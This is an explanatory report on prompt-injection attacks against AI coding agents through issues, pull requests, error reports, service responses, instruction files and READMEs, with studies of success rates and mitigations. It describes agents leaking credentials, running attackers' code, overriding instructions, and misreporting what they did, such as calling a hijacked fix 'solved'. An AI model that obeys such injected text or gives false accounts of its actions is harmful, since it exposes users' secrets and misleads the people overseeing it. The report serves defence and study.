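GitHub's Copilot Agent works on issues that people assign to it and proposes changes in a pull request. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. When someone assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent collected four credentials, including GitHub tokens, and committed them in a file to its pull request. The three runtime safeguards GitHub had added, which filtered credentials, scanned for secrets and restricted network access, did not prevent the leak.

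All three attacks exposed credentials through actions the agents needed to do their jobs. A review agent has to post comments, and a coding agent has to commit files. A project can't block these actions without losing the agent's work, so it is better off keeping credentials where the agent can't access them.

The Claude attack also depends on how a project starts the agent. By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from workflows started by a pull request from someone else's copy of the repository. Guan notes that some projects grant access anyway. Maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to grant it, because the agent needs its API key to call the model. Workflows started by an issue can receive secrets, as Cline's did, so the Gemini attack needed no such exception. The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue, but that person could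 not see the instructions.

### Small bounties and no advisories

Guan reported the Claude flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, then raised the rating to 9.4 in November after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. It paid a $100 bounty, blocked the command Guan had used, and expanded the security warnings in its documentation. Guan objected that other commands could do the same, and recommended allowing only the tools a task requires.

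Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the behaviour a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but described the weakness as a previously identified "architectural limitation".

The flaw in Anthropic's tool was rated critical but received the smallest bounty. The company told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which in effect leaves that protection to the projects that install it. Projects can only protect themselves if they know about the danger, but Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

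Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version". Pinning means fixing a workflow to one version of a tool, so updates don't arrive automatically. It protects a project against a tampered release, but somebody has to decide when to update. The Next Web points out that, without a CVE number, vulnerability scanners will not flag the old version.

The Next Web also writes that attackers are already exploiting such flaws, but it cites no attack on these three agents outside the researchers' tests. There is better evidence of attempts from Microsoft (2026), which began its own research into Claude Code Action after seeing attempted prompt injections in public repositories.

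### The pattern from June to August 2026

Microsoft found that Claude Code Action, which Cline had also used, removed credentials from the environment of commands the agent ran, but did not isolate the agent's file-reading tool in the same way. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent use that tool to read the Anthropic API key, and possibly other credentials. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code version 2.1.128.

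The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes another flaw, which let anyone get past the check on who could start the agent by registering a bot. An issue with injected instructions could then make the agent reveal a token that led to write access to the repository. Anthropic's own repository for the action was vulnerable, so an intruder could have tampered with software that many other projects run. Anthropic patched the flaw within four days of learning of it.

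A third flaw did not require the model to follow an instruction. Before version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action took its list of MCP connectors from the pull request under review and enabled all of them. OSV's *Claude Code Action* records that an attacker could use this to run code and steal the workflow's secrets (CVE-2026-47751). Cursor's earlier MCPoison flaw worked similarly.

In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. These attacks are harder to dismiss than tests on a researcher's own set-up because the vendors had chosen the settings for their own work. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that the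 three companies shipped similar defaults, so other organisations could have the same weaknesses without having changed any settings.

The attack on Claude Code started with a GitHub issue and stole GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches before assigning CVE-2026-54316, which affects Claude Code versions before 2.1.163. According to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, the CVE covers a leak through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Claude Code could visit Hugging Face without asking because the site was on a list of approved addresses. These visits changed public download counts, from which an attacker could work out the secret. Microsoft 365 Copilot's list of allowed domains had a similar weakness because Bing passed on what it received.

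CVE-2026-12537 allowed a settings file to make Google's Gemini CLI run commands on the workflow's machine before its sandbox had started. It affected versions of Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and of Google's GitHub action before 0.1.22. PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation of either flaw when they became public.

Users could look up these flaws in a public catalogue, which was an improvement on the situation in April. Both CVE numbers refer to faults in ordinary code: an allowlist that was too permissive and a sandbox that started too late. Vendors know how to number and fix such faults, but they have no comparable fix for a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text, which may be why Guan's findings received no CVE numbers.

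### How many workflows an outsider could hijack

Two groups searched public repositories to find out how common the weakness is, since tests on a few products can't measure this. Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 GitHub workflows from repositories active in the year to March 2026. They counted a workflow as hijackable if an outsider's text could reach the agent and make it misuse access the outsider didn't have, for example by leaking a credential. To test this safely, they copied repositories into private ones and replaced the secrets with invented values.

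They found 4,174 hijackable workflows built on 15 widely used GitHub actions, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor. The affected projects included Streamlit, Langflow and a popular collection of MCP servers. Several vendors acknowledged the reports or paid bounties.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use an AI agent. Its analysis program flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit 496 of them.

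Dividing the findings by the number of workflows gives 3.7% in both studies, but the match is a coincidence. The second study counted only workflows with an agent, while Fendley and colleagues selected repositories for recent activity, whether or not they used an agent. Fendley and colleagues also counted attacks in which a maintainer starts the agent after an outsider has hidden or later changed the text. The two studies support the claim that hundreds, and probably thousands, of public workflows were open to attack, but neither measures how many were attacked.

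### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably such attacks work. For each run, the researchers' program created a new repository, installed a workflow, submitted a pull request or issue containing an attack, and let GitHub start the agent. It then checked the outcome and deleted the repository. The researchers judged most attacks by their effects, such as a token in a public comment. For attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, another model judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict.

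Live tests matter because GitHub's rules can determine whether an attack works. In one experiment, an attack worked every time from the repository owner's account but failed from an outsider's because GitHub never started the agent. Simulations can also miss attacks that work. Of 14 attacks that had succeeded on GitHub, AgentDojo, the best of three existing simulated tests, missed 10, and the other two missed all 14.

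The main study tested 11 kinds of attack on workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Four of these only ran up the owner's bill, by making the agent process a very long pull request at a cost of up to $1.11 each time. Of the 10 attempts to steal credentials, 5 succeeded.

Whether an attack succeeded depended heavily on where the instructions were. A pull request can add an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and the tested agents loaded this file as guidance from the project's owner, even though nobody had accepted the pull request. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It excludes two tests on Cline's workflow and attacks that only increased costs.

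| Model | Instructions in a pull request's or issue's text | Instructions in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

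In one attack, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a file instructing the reviewer to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude wrote that the code handled the matter appropriately. This attack stole nothing, but a maintainer who relied on the review could have accepted insecure code.

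Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused the injected instruction even when it came in a file that their software told them to trust. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the newest Gemini model in the study, followed both instruction files, so a project can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

The zeros in the table don't rule out occasional successes, because the researchers ran each attack only five times per model. The five runs always agreed, but a model that followed an injected instruction once in ten attempts would still not follow it in any of five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The researchers calculated that five failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. They also rewrote two of the attacks in ten ways each, and the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change.

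Fendley and colleagues used a program that learns from each failed attempt, as a persistent attacker would. It succeeded against all nine combinations of action and model, after an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts depending on the combination. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every instruction in a pull request or issue in GitInject. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different workflows, and the workflow that ran Claude in Fendley's comparison had no safeguards of its own. They do show that a model's resistance to a fixed text is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who can keep trying.

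### What the workflow settings changed

Isbarov and colleagues also tested changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. The step that copies a repository onto GitHub's machine normally leaves the workflow's GitHub token in a file there. A one-line change that turns this off reduced the successful attacks from nine to six without affecting any of five ordinary review tasks. The change removed only that copy of the token, so the Gemini API key was still exposed.

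Restricting the agent's tools stopped the attacks that stole credentials through commands, and removing Markdown files before the review stopped the attacks through instruction files. With all three changes, two attacks still worked. One got the reviewer to approve flawed code, and the other increased the bill. The agent could still do four of the five ordinary tasks. The researchers warn that a filter for Markdown files will become incomplete because vendors keep adding other kinds of files that agents take instructions from.

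Refusing to start the agent for outside contributors stopped all nine attacks, but it also denied those contributors an automatic review. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Limiting the agent to giving advice prevented it from merging code by itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original goals.

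## Sentry and Alibaba Cloud: instructions in error reports and service responses

Developers know that strangers can write issues and pull requests, but they have less reason to distrust the output of their own tools, such as error logs, cloud service replies and test results. An agent reads such output all the time, and it enters the prompt the same way a ticket does.

In 2026 people found instructions for agents in Sentry error reports, Alibaba Cloud's replies and jqwik's test output. Outsiders could plant the instructions in Sentry, a service that records software errors. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, added its own, as did the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs.

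### Why anyone can send Sentry an error report

Sentry collects reports of crashes and other errors so that developers learn about failures on other people's machines. Much of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, and when that code fails, the browser has to send the report to an address that Sentry calls a Data Source Name (DSN). The website includes the DSN in the code it delivers to every visitor, so anyone can look it up.

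A secret password would not solve this, because every visitor's browser would need a copy. Sentry instead made the DSN write-only, so anyone who has it can submit error reports to a project but cannot read existing ones. This design was reasonable while only people read the reports, since fake reports could do little more than waste developers' time.

### A false error with a false repair

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack the firm calls "agentjacking". The attacker copies a DSN from a website's code and uses it to submit a fake error to Sentry. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the project's open Sentry issues, the agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP connector.

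The error report contains a section that looks like advice on fixing the error. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that the attacker formats this section in Markdown so that the connector's output looks just like Sentry's own template. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's package, much as Cline's agent installed a stranger's package in Khan's tests. The package runs with the developer's permissions, so the attacker can access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

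The developer asked the agent to find advice on fixing the error, and many fixes involve installing a package. An instruction to install one would therefore look less out of place in an error report than an instruction to open a password file.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with DSNs that an attacker could use, and saw more than 100 agents act on its planted errors. Muncaster gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but not the number of attempts. Some agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

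The figure of 2,388 is a poor measure of how many organisations an attacker could have harmed, because it counts all those to which an outsider could send a false report, which a public DSN is meant to allow. An organisation was at risk only if a developer there had also connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands. The 100 or so agents that acted are better evidence of that risk.

However, it is unclear who owned those agents and what their owners knew. Tenet describes "controlled testing" but also reports confirmed runs at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* mentions at least one company in the Fortune 100. According to HackRead's *Agentjacking*, the code was harmless and only confirmed that the attack worked. Neither HackRead nor Muncaster mentions whether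 the organisations had agreed to take part. If they had not, some of these runs were attacks on real companies. CPO Magazine found it unclear whether anyone else had used the method.

### Sentry's filter and Tenet's remedy

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. Sentry added a content filter but considered a broader fix difficult, according to SC Media's *agentjacking attack exploits ai coding tools with fake error reports*. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry's position is that it cannot fix the problem at its root.

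Sentry's argument has merit, because it would lose most reports from browsers if it required a login to submit them, and it does not control the agents that read them. A filter can catch known wording, but an attacker can rephrase the advice, as Aim Labs did to get past Microsoft's classifier. Sentry could still make the imitation harder by having its connector mark which text came from the sender, as Microsoft did for some of its Azure DevOps tools.

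Tenet, which sells protection for agents while they run, calls the attack invisible to every security control and argues that it can now be stopped only in the agent itself, at that stage. Tenet is right that a firewall would see only permitted actions, but an agent without permission to run commands could not have installed anything after reading the same report.

### Instructions in the record of a blocked attack

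Tenet later demonstrated similar attacks at the DEF CON security conference. One used Cloudflare's firewall, which screens requests to websites. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the firewall blocked a malicious request to a company's website and copied it word for word into a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log. It changed the settings that direct visitors to the company's website so that they pointed to the attacker's domain, then reported the problem as solved.

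Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The firewall worked as intended, and the log was accurate. The attack succeeded because the agent could change the website's settings, even though reviewing an event did not require that access.

In another demonstration, the attacker planted a false alert in Datadog, a monitoring service, using a key intended for code in the browser. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys on the internet. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command and leaked cloud credentials.

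The third demonstration again targeted Sentry, this time through its agent, Seer. Seer read a planted error report, proposed the false repair as its own and passed it to a coding agent, which ran the attacker's code. ServiceNow's agents had passed on a stranger's instructions in a similar way. Here the coding agent's advice did come from Seer, so checking the sender would not have exposed the attacker.

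### Alibaba Cloud's questions for a developer's agent

On 1 December 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX described instructions that came from Alibaba Cloud. He had been querying his account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, requests about servers, databases, billing and user identities began to fail.

Some of them returned a long block of English text addressed to an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what the agent was supposed to send back:

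- the computer's login name and the e-mail address on the developer's Git commits
- the computer's public IP address and, for a cloud machine, its provider and region
- which agent and model the developer was using, as recorded in his computer's settings
- the code repository's address
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and permitted tools

The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this. The list contains no passwords, but it would identify a person and a project. An agent's operating instructions can also include confidential details of a company's work.

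He then tried to find out where the text came from. Someone could have tampered with his copy of the tool, or a program on his computer could have altered the traffic. To check the second, he repeated the requests with his own program, which verified the server's certificate, a signed file that proves a server's right to use a web address. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac had no added certificate that would have let another program read and rewrite the connection.

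To check the tool, he used curl, a general program for sending web requests. Such requests usually include a short text that identifies the program sending them. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a Chinese news report, says that curl received the same instructions when it used the official tool's exact identifier, but not when he changed the version number or the type of computer in that identifier. A tampered copy of the tool could not explain the instructions, because curl received them without using the tool.

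These tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. But on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its systems had sent the text.

### A countermeasure against automated abuse

Alibaba Cloud said in its statement that an agent's frequent requests had triggered the company's abuse protection. The system blocked the requests and asked for details of the agent's environment to help the company distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the details only for security.

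It promised to use such countermeasures only where it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and said that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". This would end the practice the developer complained about, but The Hacker News says it is unclear whether the change is complete.

The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that does not fully explain why the developer received the text after a single request with the tool's identifier. The service may have flagged his account or connection after his earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody has confirmed this.

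The case counts as a real-world attempt because no agent is known to have sent the requested data. The developer supplied none and never contacted the address in the text. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any from other customers.

Protecting a service from abuse is legitimate, but this was a poor way to do it. Someone abusing the service could tell their agent to ignore the questions or answer falsely, while an honest customer's agent might answer truthfully. The company could have limited the number of requests without collecting anything from the customer's computer.

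Alibaba Cloud also had a more open way to recognise agents. Its *AI Mode* describes an option that makes the tool identify its caller as an AI agent in each request. An abuser could leave it off, so it would not replace other protections. It is unclear whether the developer had turned the option on.

### A protest in jqwik's test output

Johannes Link, who maintains the jqwik library, objects to generative AI and banned AI-generated contributions to the project in 2023. In version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026, he made every test run print an instruction for agents to disregard their earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (Link, 2026) describes this line as irritating to people who used the library with agents.

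People running the tests in a terminal window could not see the line, because a control code erased it before it appeared. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the line remained wherever software captured the output as text, including test logs and the output a coding agent reads. A user noticed it two days after the release, in a routine update. He decompiled the library, turning it back into readable code, and confirmed that the line matched the published source, so nobody had tampered with the release.

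Link denies hiding the change and says he added the control code because he did not want to see the line himself. The source code was public, and the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. But a user quoted on OSnews objected that the notes disclosed the policy and not the technique. The objection is persuasive, because a developer who read the warning would not have expected the output of a routine test run to include an instruction for agents to delete files.

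Hackaday found it unclear whether the line had fooled any agents. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik's May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims that agents did delete tests, but this is unconfirmed. It also reports that version 1.10.1 replaced the instruction with a plain ban on AI agents. The ban is still directed at agents, but an agent that obeys it stops using the library without deleting the developer's work.

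### Why a genuine sender was not enough

Tenet wrote its instructions to show how a criminal could steal credentials, Alibaba Cloud to control abuse, and Link to protest.

| | Sentry | Alibaba Cloud | jqwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions | An outsider | The service's operator | The library's maintainer |
| Motive | Attack, in a researchers' test | Abuse control | Protest |
| What the agent was supposed to do | Run the attacker's code | Send details of the user, computer and task | Delete tests and code |
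| Known result | More than 100 agents ran harmless test code | No agent known to have sent data | No confirmed deletion |

The motive affects who can end the problem. Alibaba Cloud could stop sending the text and Link could remove his line, but Sentry cannot stop outsiders from writing error reports without giving up much of its service.

An injected instruction can still harm the user when its author has good intentions. Link had a political purpose, but his instruction could have destroyed a developer's work. Alibaba Cloud wanted to stop abuse, but an agent that followed its instruction would have disclosed private information without asking its user.

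Checking the sender would not have helped in any of these cases. Sentry's own connector delivered the false error report, and the jqwik release matched its published source. Alibaba Cloud's certificate was valid, but as The Hacker News notes, that does not make the instructions in a response safe to follow. These checks can rule out an impostor or a tampered file, but they don't show who wrote each part of the content or whether the user would want an agent to act on it.

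A more useful test is whether the user's task requires the action. Answering a question about a cloud bill does not require the developer's commit e-mail, and running tests does not require deleting them, so an agent could reject both instructions even though they came from a genuine source. The false Sentry repair is harder to reject because fixing an error may well require a new package, so the agent needs a limit on what it can install or run, even when the advice appears to come from Sentry.

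## Codex, Amazon Q and Nx: instructions placed where an agent expects its orders

An agent should treat a Sentry error report as information, so a model that could reliably tell information from instructions would be much harder to fool with a fake report. But some text is meant to give an agent instructions. Developers write instruction files, ask agents to follow the setup steps in a project's README (the file that introduces a repository), and install programs that can start an agent with a prompt. If an attacker gets text into one of these places, the model correctly reads it as an instruction but wrongly assumes that the user approved it.

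In the Amazon Q and Nx cases of 2025, attackers placed instructions where AI agents normally get their orders, and targeted people who had not agreed to a test. Attackers apparently did the same in 2026 with a file for OpenAI's Codex. Only the Nx attack is known to have harmed its victims.

### Why agents obey instruction files

A language model keeps no memory from one session to the next, so without written instructions a developer would have to explain a project's conventions each time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of the rule files used by Cursor, describes them as system-level instructions that supply this background permanently. Codex, Cursor and other agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format for such files. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner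 kapert Agenten* (2026).

This is normally safe enough. A developer opens a project folder, reads the instruction file once and then relies on it. It stops being safe when somebody else can write to the folder. In the GitInject tests, for example, a stranger's pull request could supply the instruction file.

### An AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file that the firm found on a customer's computer. Forever sells software that monitors agents, and that software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent had started its session in the Downloads folder and was following the AGENTS.md there. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the harmful part near the end.

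Forever blocked the installation before any code ran, so the case counts as an attempt in the wild. Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to Downloads and set its name and contents.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page. Brave asked before saving files, but Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved them without asking, though they displayed a download notice. The test makes this route plausible but doesn't show that an attacker used it here. David also writes that the campaign behind function-color delivered malware to Windows computers, whereas the planted file started the installation through a macOS program. It is therefore unclear what the package would have done on the customer's machine.

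The attack requires someone to start an agent in Downloads, which people do to tidy the folder or work on a file they have just saved. Forever writes that nobody has to make a mistake for it to work. About half of Forever's customers had run an agent there. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos téléchargements* adds that Claude Code had started from that folder more than 1,300 times. These figures come from a company that sells protection against the problem, and nobody has checked them independently.

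Forever then tested Codex on the customer's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. When the researchers gave Codex any task in the folder, it first added a connector to its own settings, and the connector's start command installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any project would run the command again.

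Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. They found that Codex refused a short request to install the package but followed the instructions in the 13 KB document because it was long and dull.

The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction for Claude Code to save a small settings change. The change sent Claude Code's traffic to a server they controlled, which the file described as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied in about 50% of attempts. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the user's computer during the same session.

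The researchers considered Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two rates don't measure the difference between the products, because the files contained different instructions and only one came from a real attacker.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. That comparison is fair for reading the file, but less so for what happened next. A vendor could prevent an instruction file from changing the agent's settings, or make the agent ignore instruction files in Downloads.

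How much a trusted folder should allow is disputed, but a folder can stay trusted after its contents change. PromptArmor describes a developer who downloads a harmless open-source project and marks its folder as trusted in Codex. A later update to the project could then add a malicious settings file. Cursor's MCPoison flaw similarly let a user's approval of a connector carry over to a command they had never seen.

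### An instruction file written by a software library

An instruction file can also come from inside a project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration in which a small program used a malicious library that NVIDIA's researchers had written. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it created an AGENTS.md file there with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its summary of the changes.

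Codex had no internet access during the test, which would have kept it from sending data out. The attack did not depend on sending data, because its purpose was to get a harmful change into the code.

OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised library. This is partly right, since the library could run code before the agent read anything. But the attacker could also use the developer's own agent to propose a change that could become a permanent part of the project. A reviewer who trusts the agent's summary has no reason to look for that change, and the delay would stay in the code even if the developer later removed the library.

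### AIShellJack: 314 instructions in rule files

Forever and NVIDIA each tested a few files. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures such attacks more broadly using AIShellJack, a program that runs them automatically on Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

The researchers took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on a public library of tests that companies use to check their defences. The instructions covered 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords, creating user accounts and disabling security services. In each test, AIShellJack added one instruction to a rule file, opened the project in an editor and prompted the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). It then recorded the commands the agent ran.

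The table gives the results for one of the five projects, written in TypeScript.

| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

When Cursor chose the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Results also depended heavily on the editor. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so a model's resistance in one product doesn't predict its resistance in another.

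The count overstates how many attacks fully succeeded, because AIShellJack recorded a success even when the agent ran only part of the intended command. The researchers checked 339 results by hand. They agreed with the program's classification in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If that share holds across all the tests, the highest rate falls from 84% to about 75% when only complete attacks are counted.

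Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of 20 of the instructions. Of the 20 attacks, 17 worked when the text presented the harmful action as a mandatory first step, and none worked when it said only that the action was for debugging. The "mandatory" wording may have worked so well because a rule file is a natural place for mandatory steps. The developer's request made much less difference. Even when the request was to rewrite the README and didn't mention the rule file, the agent read the file and 18 of 20 attacks succeeded.

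All tests ran with automatic approval of commands, so they measure what happens when no person is checking. In a further experiment, the instruction was to put the commands into the project's source code, and the agent wrote code with harmful patterns in 277 of 314 tests. Such code could run the next time the developer started the program, without an approval prompt for each command. A developer who read the changes might notice it, however.

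The researchers chose the models in May 2025 and tested Cursor 1.2.2 and VS Code 1.102, so the rates describe products that are now more than a year old. They ran each test only once, which is enough to estimate an average over 314 instructions but not to show how reliably any single instruction works.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about skills, which developers also download from strangers. Publishing one takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The paper cites a Snyk scan of 3,984 public skills that found critical security problems in 13.4%. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined injected instructions with ordinary malware. The scan doesn't show how many people installed these malicious skills.

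Some planted files work without a model. Google Cloud describes a malicious file in the Cursor settings folder of a supposed coding challenge, which its analysts linked to a known group of attackers. The editor itself reads the file when someone opens the folder, so an agent that refused every injected instruction would not have protected that person.

### Setup steps in an unfamiliar repository

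When a developer asks an agent to set up a project, the steps in the project's README become part of the task, even though a README is written for people and agents are not built to obey it the way they obey AGENTS.md.

Mozilla's 0DIN, an AI security research team, used this in a demonstration against Claude Code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered the demonstration on 1 July, and an article reposted on SoylentNews describes the steps. The repository contained only a few ordinary-looking files and no malicious code. Its README included instructions to install a package designed to fail the first time it ran. To fix the error, the agent ran the package's initialisation command.

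That command started a script that fetched its next instruction from a DNS record, an entry in the public directory computers use to look up internet addresses. The instruction opened a connection that gave the researchers control of the developer's account on the computer. Claude Code reported only that the environment was ready.

Falcon Internet quotes 0DIN's explanation: "Claude Code never decided to open a shell. It decided to fix an error." Checking whether the task required each action would not have helped much, because setting up the project did require fixing the error. The harmful text never passed through the model, so a filter on the prompt could not have caught it. 0DIN recommends that agents inspect what a setup step will run. To avoid harm in this case, an agent would have had to follow the script as far as the DNS record, or work in an environment where an unknown program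 could do little damage.

The method also works without such an elaborate chain. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes another study, in which researchers added a false setup step, such as file synchronisation, to READMEs. Agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

Developers may also ask an agent to check a repository they don't trust. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026) describes a demonstration by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. They added a few files, including a README note that recommended a security script, to a copy of a well-known Python library. When they asked Claude Code or Codex to test the project's security, the agent ran the script, which started a hidden program.

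The attack required a mode in which the agent approves commands that it judges safe. The researchers designed the attack around Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked against Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models sometimes detected a mismatch between the hidden program and its supposed source code, yet still ran the program. Claude Code asks the user to confirm trust in a folder if it finds certain settings files there, but a README does not trigger that prompt.

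### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt in an official release

In the next two cases, the attacker's prompt came with software that people had chosen to install. In July 2025 Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant, with a prompt that an outsider had added. The prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and then use the user's Amazon credentials to delete cloud resources.

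According to Amazon's security bulletin, the outsider got in through a GitHub token in the extension's build system that had broader rights than it should have had. The outsider used the token to add code containing the prompt to the extension's public GitHub repository, and Amazon's normal release process then delivered that code to users. The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with the destructive prompt and let it act without asking for approval.

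Amazon says a syntax error kept the code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' environments. The company revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-8217. Someone claiming to be the attacker told the news site 404 Media that the prompt was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security.

Both accounts agree that the code was faulty, but both come from interested parties. No safeguard in the agent prevented damage. According to Amazon, the agent never received the prompt, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have obeyed. An outsider was still able to get a prompt into an official release.

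### Nx: malware that used the victim's own agents

Nx is a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025 somebody published tampered versions of several Nx packages on npm, in an attack known as s1ngularity. The packages stayed available for several hours, and the attack had real victims.

The Nx maintainers traced the attack to an automated GitHub workflow that inserted pull request titles into a shell command. Code written in a title could therefore run on the workflow's machine, and the attacker used this to steal the npm publishing token. The break-in did not involve an AI model. Six months later, someone tampered with Cline's release in an attack that also began with a title, but in that case an agent read it.

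The attackers used agents later, on the victims' computers. The tampered packages contained a script that ran during installation and collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval requests turned off and told it to list files that might hold passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then posted what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

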